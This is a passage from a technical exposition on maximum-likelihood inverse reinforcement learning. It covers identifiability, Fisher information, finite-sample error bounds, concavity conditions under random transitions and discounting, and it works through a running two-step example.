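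The information is therefore small when the demonstrator hardly ever errs. If the true θ were 5, it would be 0.013, and the learner would need about 30 times as many trajectories for the same precision. The information is also small when choices are almost random. With θ = 1, it is 0.020 at a temperature of 5, where choices are almost random, and 0.009 at a temperature of 0.1, where the demonstrator hardly ever errs. It can also be small because features are much the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, because the demonstrator seldom reaches informative states, or because features rise and fall together. In this last case, each feature may have large advantages, but some combination of them has almost none.

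A learner who can choose the environment can reduce this problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds up the information matrices from demonstrations in different environments. Its method first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most information. In the paper's experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

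The choice matters in the two-step example. Demonstrations on the original roads do not determine the weight on the previous section's second feature. On the swapped roads, the information about that weight is 0.954 per trajectory and the full information matrix is non-singular, so demonstrations there determine both weights.

### How far the good behaviour extends

A non-singular Fisher information at θ* guarantees that the expected log-likelihood is concave near θ*, but this neighbourhood may be small. For a linear reward, the formula above gives −I(θ) as the population Hessian at every θ, so the expected log-likelihood is concave everywhere. It is still unclear how far from θ* it remains approximately quadratic, which matters because the usual error formulas rely on that approximation.

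The tool for this is pseudo-self-concordance, a limit on how fast curvature can change relative to its own size. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, trace it to Bach's earlier work on logistic regression. The condition allows curvature to shrink, but only gradually, so it can hold for a log-likelihood that flattens out far from its peak. An ordinary lower bound on curvature would be useless for such a function because it would have to hold everywhere.

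Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the population log-likelihood of a linear reward has this property. Summing the feature advantages along a trajectory gives a vector, and B is the greatest length that this vector can have at any θ. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is an average of products of two such sums, and the third derivative is an average of products of three. The extra factor is at most B/β per unit of distance, so moving a distance r changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(Br/β).

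Their neighbourhood is an ellipsoid around the solution, consisting of all θ for which

(θ − θ*)ᵀ I(θ*) (θ − θ*) ≤ β²λ / B²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of I(θ*). It extends a distance β/B in the least informative direction and less far in the others. Inside it, every curvature is within a factor of e (about 2.72) of its value at θ*. The shortfall in log-likelihood is between 0.37 and 0.72 times the expression on the left. For an exact parabola it would be 0.5 times.

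In the two-step example B is 2, so the ellipsoid is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The actual curvature changes from −0.470 at one end to −0.298 at the other, much less than the theory allows. The guarantee gets weaker in long problems with random transitions. Suppose that the sum of a trajectory's features from any step to the end never has a norm greater than F. Then B can be taken as 2F if transitions are deterministic, but the general bound is 2F times the number of steps.

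### How sampling noise moves the peak

A learner with finite data climbs the empirical log-likelihood, whose peak is somewhere near θ* but not at it. In the two-step example, the empirical log-likelihood is

mθ − log(e^θ + e^−θ + 2),

where m is the average feature total in the sample. Noise affects only m, so it tilts the curve without changing its curvature. The peak is at log((1 + m)/(1 − m)). This is 1 when m has its expected value of 0.462, and 1.10 if the sample average happens to be 0.50. With 100 trajectories, m is typically off by about 0.063, which moves the peak by about 0.16.

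With a very small sample, the likelihood may have no peak. If every trajectory is "a, then up", then m is 1 and the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. With five trajectories, the chance of this is about 4%.

Classical statistics describes what happens as the number of trajectories n grows without limit. As Ostrovskii and Bach summarise, the error in θ becomes normally distributed with covariance I(θ*)⁻¹/n, and the expected shortfall in population log-likelihood approaches d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters. This doesn't tell us how many trajectories we need before we can trust these approximations.

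Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour answer this for a related estimator, min-max inverse reinforcement learning. It picks the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable return, counting the entropy bonus, and its population optimum is the same as that of maximum likelihood. Call the estimate θ̂. When the model is right, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

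(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I(θ*) (θ̂ − θ*) ≲ D log(1/δ)/n + F² log²(1/δ)/(β²λn²).

The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a numerical constant, and D is the effective dimension divided by β. D equals the number of parameters when transitions are deterministic and can be larger otherwise. The first term dominates for large n, so the squared error shrinks like 1/n, and quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the error in θ. Because the error is weighted by I(θ*), the bound is tighter in directions of θ about which the data are more informative.

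The result requires a non-singular I(θ*) and a minimum sample size,

n ≳ B log(1/δ) max{BD, F} / (β²λ).

In the proof, this condition comes from sampling noise. The sample's feature totals differ from their expected values, and this difference tilts the likelihood surface. Inside the ellipsoid, the surface curves enough to limit how far a given tilt can move the peak. The sample has to be large enough that the peak stays inside the ellipsoid.

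For the two-step example and 95% confidence, the constants in their proof require about 750 trajectories. With that many, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.37 of the truth, whereas the classical formula gives a margin of about 0.11. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for planning an experiment. Villin and colleagues need a similar condition before their method can start choosing environments, and the amount of information it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. They report that the method worked well after a much shorter initial phase than their theory requires.

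No other estimator can improve on the 1/n rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any estimator and any small region of parameters, some true parameter in the region makes the weighted squared error at least c·d/n with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the upper and lower bounds depend on d and n in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. Their actual values still differ, because the constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014.

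### When the bounds carry over to maximum likelihood

If the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, as in the two-step example, min-max and maximum likelihood give the same estimate, and everything above applies to both.

With random transitions, maximum likelihood and min-max still have the same population peak and are both correct in the limit, but their estimates from finite data differ. Suppose a leads to y only half the time and to z otherwise. Min-max then needs about 53% more trajectories to reach the same precision. It matches feature totals, which now depend partly on whether the demonstrator happened to reach y. Maximum likelihood conditions each choice on the state in which it was made, so chance in the transitions adds no noise of this kind. In general, D is d plus a term for randomness in the transitions, while the corresponding quantity for maximum likelihood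 is d.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a similar analysis would give maximum likelihood the better bound, but they leave the proof to future work. Random transitions change the curvature of the empirical log-likelihood as well as its gradient, so a proof would have to show that the empirical Hessian stays close to its average. Liu and Harchaoui have a result of this type for general losses, but they assume that the loss from each observation is convex. With random transitions, the negative log-likelihood of one trajectory may not be convex.

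In the same paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show a weaker guarantee for maximum likelihood with random transitions. When the model is right, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true trajectory distributions (another measure of how much they differ) shrinks like d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee holds for any sample size, but it limits the error in behaviour, not in θ, and assumes that the learner has found the global maximum.

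All of these bounds are for a linear reward with a fixed number of weights. For more flexible rewards, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) estimates particular quantities instead of the whole reward, such as the value of a fixed policy or the value that the demonstrator could achieve with fewer actions to choose from. Its estimators correct for the bias of machine-learning methods, and their errors shrink like 1/√n and become normally distributed. A learner can therefore get reliable error bars for some predictions without a concave peak in the space of network weights.

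### Starting outside the neighbourhood

A concave neighbourhood helps a gradient method only if the method starts in it or enters it. If the records in the two-step example contain only opening moves, the log-likelihood still has a stationary point at θ = 1, where its curvature is −0.138, the first choice's share of the information. But it also has a minimum at 0 and a peak at −1 as high as the one at 1, and it is convex between about −0.52 and 0.52.

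A climb from 0.1 starts where the curve is convex, but it follows the slope to the right, into the concave region, and ends at the true value. A climb from −0.1 ends at −1, a false maximum that predicts "down" where the demonstrator prefers "up". The two peaks have the same curvature, so checking the Hessian at the end of the climb can't show which one the learner has found.

If the population log-likelihood has a false maximum, collecting more opening moves would not remove it, because a large sample will reproduce it. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) studies how stationary points change when a sample replaces the population. It assumes that no stationary point of the population loss has zero curvature in any direction, and it places some conditions on noise and smoothness. Once the sample is larger than the number of parameters by roughly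 a logarithmic factor, the empirical stationary points correspond one to one with those of the population, with minima matching minima and saddles matching saddles. In other estimation problems, researchers often avoid false maxima with a two-stage method, in which a rough first estimate lands near the truth and a local search refines it.

### When the model is wrong

The proof that θ* is stationary holds only if the demonstrator's policy is exactly π_θ*. If it isn't, the population log-likelihood usually peaks at a different parameter. Ostrovskii and Bach describe this peak as a projection, the parameter whose distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution.

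Suppose the demonstrator in the two-step example has θ = 1 but plans with ordinary Q-values, so it picks a with probability 0.731. If the learner assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, the gradient at θ = 1 is 0.095 instead of zero, and the likelihood peaks at θ = 1.26. The curvature there is −0.345, so the peak looks like an ordinary, well-determined maximum. More data brings the estimate closer to 1.26. The Fisher identity also fails. The sampling variance of the estimate is 22% larger than the curvature implies, so the usual error bars would be too narrow even for the estimate's spread around 1.26.

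How far a wrong model can distort the inferred reward is partly an open question. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that the error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the assumed policy if both the true and assumed policies are strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of each action curves downwards in θ by at least a fixed amount. Without this condition, the paper constructs adversarial demonstrators for which no such bound holds.

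*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that has gone mostly unexamined. The two-step example supports the objection. As θ goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the probability of a falls from 0.607 to 0.5 and rises back to 0.607, which a log-concave function can't do. The full log-likelihood in this example is still concave and peaks at the true θ. So strong log-concavity is a much stronger requirement than a non-singular Fisher information, and even very simple planning problems can violate it.

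Villin and colleagues find that their guarantees for transfer to new environments still hold when the assumed temperature is wrong, but with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is under the assumed model. An incorrect discount can be harder to diagnose. It changes how the model values every later state, so it can move the peak away from θ* while leaving it just as smooth and sharply curved.

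## When is every stationary point a global solution?

With a linear reward, a fixed finite horizon and no discounting, every stationary point of the population log-likelihood is a global maximum. The same holds for a finite sample if transitions are deterministic. If they are random, the finite-sample log-likelihood may not be concave, and a search can then stop at a local maximum below the global one.

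The Hessian in the previous section is negative semidefinite everywhere, so the population log-likelihood is concave. A more elementary derivation shows which assumptions concavity needs and what goes wrong in a finite sample.

### The telescoping identity

Under the soft-optimal policy, β times the log-probability of an action is Q − V, which we can write as

β log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + E[V_θ(s′) | sₜ, aₜ] − V_θ(sₜ).

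Each step adds the expected value of the next state, and the step after it subtracts the value of the state that actually came next. The residual is the difference between the two:

δₜ = V_θ(sₜ₊₁) − E[V_θ(s′) | sₜ, aₜ].

It measures luck. A positive residual means that the demonstrator landed in a better state than the action leads to on average. When we add up the steps of a trajectory, all the soft values cancel except the first one and the residuals:

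β ℓ(θ; τ) = Σ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) − V_θ(s₀) − Σ δₜ.

Now average over the demonstrator's trajectories. Good and bad luck balance out after every action, so the residuals disappear:

β L(θ) = E[ Σ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ].

The population log-likelihood is therefore the reward the demonstrator collects under θ, minus the most any policy could achieve under θ (including the entropy bonus), all divided by β. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) treats this as a case of a standard reinforcement learning result that expresses the difference in return between two policies as an expected advantage.

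The derivation doesn't assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, but it does assume that the learner has the right transition probabilities, since otherwise the residuals don't average to zero. Gleave and Toyer likewise require the demonstrator to act in the learner's own decision problem. The records must also run to the last step. If they stop early, as in the earlier example with only opening moves, nothing cancels the last expected value.

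### Why this makes the log-likelihood concave

Fix a policy π and let φ(π) be the vector of feature totals that it collects on average. With a linear reward, its return including the entropy bonus is θ·φ(π) + βH(π), where H(π) is the total entropy of its choices. As a function of θ this is a straight line, or a plane if there are several weights. The optimal soft value at the start is the largest of these returns:

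E[V_θ(s₀)] = max over π of [ θ·φ(π) + βH(π) ].

A maximum of straight lines is convex, because it bends only upwards, where one line overtakes another. The demonstrator's expected reward is linear in θ. Subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function, so L is concave.

In the two-step example, the uniformly random policy has an average feature total of 0 and an entropy of 1.386, so its line is flat at 1.386. The demonstrator's policy gives the line 1.164 + 0.462θ. The policy that always picks a and then "up" has zero entropy, and its line is θ. At each θ, the soft value is the height of the highest such line, log(e^θ + e^−θ + 2), which equals 2 log(2 cosh(θ/2)). Each soft-optimal policy's line touches this curve at the θ where the policy is optimal.

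The demonstrator's average feature total, 0.462, is tanh(1/2), so the population log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ tanh(1/2) − 2 log(2 cosh(θ/2)),

and its slope is tanh(1/2) − tanh(θ/2). Since tanh always increases, the slope is positive below θ = 1, zero at 1 and negative above it. There is one stationary point, and it is the true reward.

The gap between the curve and the demonstrator's line also gives the shortfall in log-likelihood. At θ = 0, the curve is at 1.386 and the line is at 1.164, so the gap is 0.222, which is the shortfall we found earlier. At θ = 1, the gap is zero and the log-likelihood is −1.164, which is minus the entropy of the demonstrator's choices.

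Maximising the population likelihood therefore means finding the reward under which the demonstrator is closest to optimal, which is the criterion of min-max inverse reinforcement learning from the previous section. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two problems are equivalent at the population level for any class of rewards. Only the step from the identity to concavity requires a linear reward.

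### A zero gradient means matched features

When θ changes slightly, the best policy changes too, but the change in policy has no first-order effect on the soft value, because the policy already maximized it. The gradient of the soft value is therefore φ(π_θ), the current model's average feature totals. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then 1/β times the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's, as stated in the first section.

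At a stationary point, the model therefore collects the same feature totals as the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that this guarantees the learned policy earns as much as the demonstrator under any reward linear in those features, including the true one. The guarantee holds even if the estimated weights are wrong.

Matching features is a weaker condition than matching behaviour, so a wrong model can match the demonstrator's features but not its behaviour. The demonstrator from the previous section who plans with ordinary Q-values picks a with probability 0.731 and then goes up with probability 0.881. The likelihood peaks at θ = 1.26, where the model picks a with probability 0.655 and then goes up with probability 0.925. Both collect 0.557 of the feature on average, so the gradient is zero. This peak is the global maximum and the only stationary point, but it recovers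 neither the true reward nor the demonstrator's behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a discounted version, starting from the problem of finding the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's features. They introduce one multiplier for each feature to enforce the match, and prove that choosing the best multipliers is the same problem as maximising the likelihood over linear rewards, with the multipliers as reward weights. Any stationary solution is therefore globally optimal, but it need not be unique, because potential shaping can still create a ridge.

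### What a finite sample changes

If transitions are deterministic, the next state is always the expected one, and every residual is zero. The empirical log-likelihood is then the sample's average reward minus the soft value at the start. This is still a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it remains concave when the starting state is random. The learner averages the soft values of the starting states it observed, and an average of convex functions is convex.

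With random transitions, the residuals remain. Suppose the sample contains N cases of some action in some state at a given step. The residuals from these cases add up to

Σ [ N(s′) − N P(s′) ] V_θ(s′), summing over next states s′,

where N(s′) is how often s′ came next and N P(s′) is how often we would expect it. The log-likelihood contains this sum with a minus sign. A state that came up less often than expected therefore adds a positive multiple of its soft value, which curves upwards. If this outweighs the downward curvature of the other terms, the log-likelihood isn't concave.

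As the sample grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities and the residuals average out. A learner could also remove the residuals by using the observed frequencies at each step as its transition probabilities. This makes N(s′) equal to N P(s′), so the log-likelihood is concave again, but the learner then plans with an inaccurate model of the environment.

The literature hasn't always distinguished between finite and infinite data. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Pignat and colleagues, 2020) defines the log-likelihood as a sum over a given set of demonstrations and describes it as concave, without restricting the transitions. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) had already limited the corresponding statement to deterministic problems, adding in a footnote that for random transitions a non-convex log-likelihood makes better use of finite data.

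### A log-likelihood that is not concave

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and a temperature of 1. The demonstrator starts in x and chooses between going directly to y and gambling, which leads to x or y with equal probability. This choice earns nothing. At the second step, the demonstrator can take a reward, worth θ_x in x and θ_y in y, or leave it and get 0.

The data consist of one trajectory, in which the demonstrator gambles, lands in y and takes the reward. The soft values at the second step are V(x) = log(1 + e^θ_x) and V(y) = log(1 + e^θ_y). Going directly is worth V(y) and gambling is worth the average of V(x) and V(y), so the negative log-likelihood is

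log(1 + exp(½[V(y) − V(x)])) + log(1 + e^−θ_y).

The first term comes from the gamble and the second from taking the reward. The table shows their total at two rewards and at their midpoint, and how it splits into the min-max loss (the best achievable value minus the observed reward) and the residual, ½[V(y) − V(x)].

| (θ_x, θ_y) | P(gamble) | P(take in y) | Min-max loss | Residual | Negative log-likelihood |
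|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.280 | 0.982 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.203 | 0.953 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.258 | 0.881 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The trajectory has probability 0.275 at one end, 0.228 at the other and 0.193 at the midpoint. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave, since a concave function's value at the midpoint is at least the average of its values at the ends. No increasing rescaling of the likelihood could make it concave either, because the midpoint would still have a lower value than both ends. The min-max loss behaves as a convex function should, so the lower likelihood at the midpoint comes entirely from the residual.

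A second trajectory can remove the problem. If the demonstrator gambles again and this time lands in x, the new residual is −½[V(y) − V(x)]. The two residuals cancel at every θ, and the log-likelihood of the pair is concave.

### Does the example have a false maximum?

It is tempting to conclude from the table that gradient ascent could get stuck in this example, but it can't. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to θ_x is

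−½ P(direct) P(take in x),

where both probabilities are those of the model. Neither is ever zero, so increasing θ_x always improves the fit. The example has no stationary point at all, and hence no false maximum.

Gradient ascent instead moves the parameters towards infinity. With small enough steps, the gradient approaches zero. Because θ_x always increases, P(direct) must then approach zero, and the derivative in θ_y can then approach zero only if P(take in y) approaches one. The probability of the trajectory therefore approaches one from every starting point. At θ_x = 10 and θ_y = 5, it is 0.92.

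A small change does create a false maximum. Suppose the learner knows part of the reward and has only one unknown weight, w, with θ_x = −1 + 3w and θ_y = 3 + w. These rewards form the straight line through the three rewards in the table. Along this line, the likelihood has a local peak near (−6.69, 1.10), where the trajectory has probability 0.25. On the other side of the dip at the midpoint, the probability rises towards one. A search along the line from (−4, 2) ends at the local peak, while one from (2, 4) continues towards infinity.

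The difference is that one weight now has to fit two choices. The log-likelihood is concave in the log-odds of the choices, whatever the transitions. If the weights can adjust the log-odds of every observed choice independently, a zero gradient in the weights implies a zero gradient in the log-odds, so the point is a global maximum. In the original example, θ_y controls whether the demonstrator takes the reward in y, and θ_x can then give the gamble whatever probability best fits the data.

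Every stationary point is also a global solution when the reward is unrestricted, because for any set of choice probabilities there is a reward that produces it. The likelihood therefore has no false maxima, even with a small sample and random transitions, but it determines the reward only up to shaping. Restricting the reward can remove this ambiguity, but it also makes false maxima possible.

More data should help a restricted learner, since the population log-likelihood is concave on every line. If its peak is strict, the theorem of Mei, Bai and Montanari from the previous section suggests that the log-likelihood of a large enough sample will also have a single stationary point, under their conditions on noise and smoothness. The risk of extra stationary points is greatest when an outcome is rare in the sample but strongly affects the demonstrator's plans.

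### Peaks at infinity

A concave log-likelihood can also lack a stationary point. A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so its average feature totals lie strictly inside the range that policies can achieve. If the sample's average totals are at the edge of this range, no finite θ matches them. The earlier sample containing only "a, then up" gave no peak because its average is 1, the top of the range in the two-step example.

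When transitions are random, the sample average can by chance fall outside the range that policies can achieve. Suppose again that a leads to y only half the time and to z otherwise, so no policy can average more than 0.5. If all five trajectories in a sample reach y and the demonstrator goes up in four of them, the sample average is 0.6. The min-max objective is then 0.6θ minus a soft value that grows like 0.5θ, so it rises without limit as θ increases. The likelihood of the same sample peaks at about θ = 1.02, because it takes into account only the demonstrator's choices, not the chance of reaching y.

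Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid infinite estimates in their guarantees by confining θ to a ball of fixed radius. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the size of the weights is another remedy. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's result that this amounts to requiring the features to match only within a margin of error.

In the deterministic two-step example, a penalty of 0.1|θ| on the average log-likelihood gives an estimate of 2.94 when every trajectory is "a, then up". The penalty keeps the problem concave but shifts the maximum. With unlimited data the estimate would be 0.76 instead of 1, so the learner has to reduce the penalty as the sample grows.

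### Concavity or efficiency

The min-max loss is convex in the reward for every sample, whatever the transitions. This makes it safer to optimise, but it can use the data much less efficiently.

For one trajectory, the min-max gradient (in the direction of improvement) is the observed feature totals minus the model's average. The likelihood gradient also subtracts the part of the observed totals that was due to luck, and divides the result by β. In the gambling example, the two gradients have opposite signs in θ_x at (−1, 3). The likelihood gradient is +0.107, because choosing to gamble suggests that x is worth reaching. The min-max gradient is −0.027, because the demonstrator collected nothing in x. As min-max continues, it approaches a policy that goes directly to y, although the demonstrator gambled.

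This is an extreme case with a single trajectory. The two gradients agree on average over many trajectories, but the extra noise makes the min-max estimate less precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the variance of the feature totals into a part from the demonstrator's choices and a part from the transitions. When a leads to y only half the time and the true θ is 1, the choices contribute 0.152 and the transitions 0.080. The transition part is why min-max needed 53% more trajectories in the previous section.

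There is no upper limit on how many more trajectories min-max can need than maximum likelihood. Suppose a coin toss after the first choice in the original two-step example adds or subtracts 10 from the feature total, whatever the demonstrator does. The toss doesn't affect any choice, so the likelihood stays the same. The variance of the feature totals rises from 0.393 to 100.393, and min-max needs about 255 times as many trajectories as maximum likelihood for the same precision.

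Many algorithms described as maximum likelihood in fact use the min-max gradient. Troussard and colleagues update the weights by the difference between the sample's feature totals and the model's, and the sampled update of Zeng and colleagues has the same form when the reward is linear. On a fixed data set with random transitions, such an update climbs the concave min-max objective, even though the likelihood may not be concave. This avoids false maxima but makes the estimates less precise.

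Maximum likelihood and min-max agree exactly, even on finite data with random transitions, when the rewards have the form β log π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that min-max over these rewards is the same as fitting the policy π directly by maximum likelihood. Every soft value is zero under such a reward, so there are no residuals. But as we saw earlier, this reward predicts behavior no better than a copied policy does when the transitions change.

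Other convex formulations do not use the likelihood. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, revive a method that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. It requires every demonstrated action to be at least as good as the alternatives. Among the rewards that meet this condition, it picks one that has few nonzero entries and gives the demonstrated actions a large margin over the next-best ones. On a 16 × 16 grid it took 1.65 seconds, and the best actions under the recovered reward matched the true best actions in 94% of states. The solution is easy to reproduce, but the method selects it for its large margin and few nonzero entries, and the demonstrator's true reward need not have either property. If the demonstrations are strongly inconsistent with optimal behaviour, the method is likely to return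 a reward of zero everywhere.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when transitions are random, even in problems small enough to list every state. One candidate is to compute the min-max estimate and then increase the likelihood from there. Classical theory supports this in the limit of many trajectories: if the error of the first estimate shrinks like 1/√n, a single Newton step on the log-likelihood (a step that uses the curvature as well as the slope) is enough to reach the precision of maximum likelihood. A guarantee is still missing for samples of realistic size, where a dip in the likelihood may separate the min-max estimate from the global maximum.

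## How does the assumed discount shape the log-likelihood?

The assumed discount γ can enter the log-likelihood in two places. In the model of the demonstrator's planning, γ multiplies the soft value of the next state, so it determines how much a choice now reveals about later rewards. Many papers also weight the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t. The discount in the planning model is an assumption about the demonstrator, while the step weights are a choice about how to score the fit, and the learner can choose different ones.

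In the two-step example, suppose the learner assumes a discount of γ = 0. If the choice at step t has weight γ^t, only the first choice counts. The model makes a and b equally likely for every θ, so the log-likelihood is −log 2 everywhere and doesn't identify θ. If both choices have equal weight, the choice in y also counts, and the log-likelihood has a single peak at θ = 1.

### The discounted likelihood

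Gleave and Toyer define the discounted likelihood of a trajectory by raising each action's probability to the power γ^t:

p_θ,γ(τ) = p(s₀) Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)^(γ^t), multiplying over steps t.

Raising each action's probability to the power γ^t moves the probabilities of later actions towards 1, so they affect the product less. This definition was introduced because its gradient is the difference between the demonstrator's and the model's discounted feature totals, as in discounted feature matching. Zeng and colleagues maximise the same function of θ. They also raise the transition probabilities to the power γ^t, but this makes no difference because those terms don't depend on θ. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the discounted log-likelihood for rewards given by neural networks.

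Gleave and Toyer point out that the discounted likelihood is not a normalised probability when γ is below 1. In the two-step example with γ = 0.5, the discounted likelihoods of the four trajectories sum to 1.34 at θ = 1 and to 1.41 at θ = 0.

This affects error bars, because the curvature at θ* no longer equals minus the variance of the gradient. If the demonstrator and the learner both plan with a discount of 0.5 and the true θ is 1, the curvature of the discounted log-likelihood is −0.152, but the variance of its gradient is 0.094. A learner who treated 0.152 as the Fisher information would report standard errors 27% too large. With discounted weights, the learner also needs 9% more trajectories than with equal weights to reach the same precision.

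### What the weights leave unchanged

As we saw earlier, weighting the steps by γ^t keeps θ* a global maximum of the population log-likelihood if the model is right. The same argument covers any non-negative step weights, which may depend on the current state and the history before it, but not on the action the demonstrator is about to take. For instance, if the learner discarded half of the trajectories that open with b, the share opening with a would rise from 0.607 to 0.755, and the maximum would move.

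Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that discounting the likelihood doesn't change the optimum if the model class is expressive enough. It is expressive enough if some parameter reproduces the demonstrator's policy in every state. If none does, the weights determine which choices the model fits best. For example, the earlier demonstrator who plans with ordinary Q-values has a true θ of 1, but the likelihood with equal weights peaks at 1.26. Halving the weight on the second choice moves the peak to 1.39, and cutting it to a tenth moves it to 1.59.

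### A condition for concavity

The weights can change the shape of the log-likelihood around its peak even when they don't move the peak. For a linear reward, a short calculation gives a condition under which the population log-likelihood is concave.

Let ωₜ be the weight on step t. With a discount, the previous section's formula for the log-probability of an action becomes

β log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[V_θ(s′) | sₜ, aₜ] − V_θ(sₜ).

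Multiply by ωₜ, add up the steps and average over the demonstrator's trajectories. If the learner has the right transition probabilities, the middle term averages to the value of the state that comes next:

β L(θ) = E[ Σ ωₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] + γ Σ ωₜ E[V_θ(sₜ₊₁)] − Σ ωₜ E[V_θ(sₜ)].

The last two sums contain the same soft values with different weights, so we can collect them state by state. Define

w(s) = Σ ωₜ Pr(sₜ = s)

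wP(s) = Σ ωₜ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s), both summing over steps t.

The first is the total weight on state s. The second is the weight that arrives in s one step later, when each step passes its own weight on to the next state. In these terms,

β L(θ) = E[ Σ ωₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − Σ [ w(s) − γ wP(s) ] V_θ(s), summing over states s in the last term.

With a linear reward, the first term is linear in θ. Each soft value V_θ(s) is convex in θ, for the reason given in the previous section. If no bracket is negative, the second sum is convex too, and subtracting it leaves a concave function. The population log-likelihood is therefore concave if

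w(s) ≥ γ wP(s) in every state s.

If the problem has a fixed last step, the soft value depends on how many steps remain, so the same situation at two different times counts as two states. Under the condition, the weight at each step must then be at least γ times the weight at the step before.

The argument doesn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal or to have discount γ. It depends only on how often the demonstrator visits each state, which the learner can estimate from the records before fitting anything. The γ in the condition is the learner's assumed discount, so assuming a lower γ makes the condition easier to meet.

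### Which weights satisfy it

The table gives the bracket for several choices of weights. In the last two rows, the records stop after T steps although the problem continues, and μ(s) is the long-run share of time the demonstrator spends in s.

| Step weights | w(s) − γ wP(s) | Concavity guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with γ = 0 | w(s) | Yes |
| γ^t | Pr(s₀ = s) | Yes |
| ρ^t | Pr(s₀ = s) + (ρ − γ) wP(s) | If ρ ≥ γ |
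| γ^t, stopping after T steps | Pr(s₀ = s) − γ^T Pr(s_T = s) | Only if no bracket is negative |
| Equal, stopping after T steps, with s₀ drawn from μ | (1 − γ) T μ(s) | Yes |

At γ = 0 the soft values of later states no longer matter, and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(r_θ(s, a)/β). This is logistic regression (multinomial if there are more than two actions), with the features as explanatory variables. Its log-likelihood is concave for every sample and every set of weights, even if transitions are random or the records stop early. But the model assumes the demonstrator never looks ahead, and if that is wrong, the log-likelihood may peak far from the true reward.

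With weights γ^t, all the brackets vanish except those at possible starting states. This is the discounted form of the telescoping identity in the previous section. Discounting the likelihood is convenient because the weights then fall exactly as fast as the condition allows.

For weights ρ^t, the bracket follows from w(s) = Pr(s₀ = s) + ρ wP(s). Equal weights are the case ρ = 1, so they satisfy the condition for any assumed discount up to 1 if the records are complete. Weights that fall faster than the assumed discount can violate it. Suppose the choice in the second state comes 40 steps after the opening move, with no choices in between. If the learner assumes γ = 1 but uses the weights 0.9^t, the second choice has a weight of 0.015, and the log-likelihood has a false maximum near θ = −0.9. The false maximum disappears if the learner uses equal weights, or if it keeps the weights 0.9^t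 and plans with γ = 0.9.

### Records that stop early

If the records stop after T steps, the last recorded action passes weight on to a state whose own choice the learner doesn't see. With weights γ^t, the log-likelihood becomes

β L(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[V_θ(s₀)] + γ^T E[V_θ(s_T)], summing over the T recorded steps.

The final term is convex and can outweigh the concave term before it, but it shrinks as the records get longer. Wei and colleagues suggest that a learner can stop at about 1/(1 − γ) steps and get nearly the same estimator as from an infinite trajectory. If the model is correct, stopping there doesn't move the population peak. But for γ = 0.99 it means stopping after 100 steps, when γ^T is still 0.37 and the convex term is far from negligible. It takes about 460 steps for γ^T to fall to 0.01.

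With equal weights, whether the condition holds depends on how the records begin. If they begin at a typical moment in a long-running process, the states follow μ from the start, and even a single recorded step per trajectory gives a concave population log-likelihood. If they begin in a special state, the condition can fail at other states. For a state that never occurs at the start and is equally likely at every later step, the condition holds only if T is at least 1/(1 − γ). With the monthly discount of 0.9999 that Rust assumed for Harold Zurcher, T would have to be at least 10,000 months, but Rust had only ten years of data.

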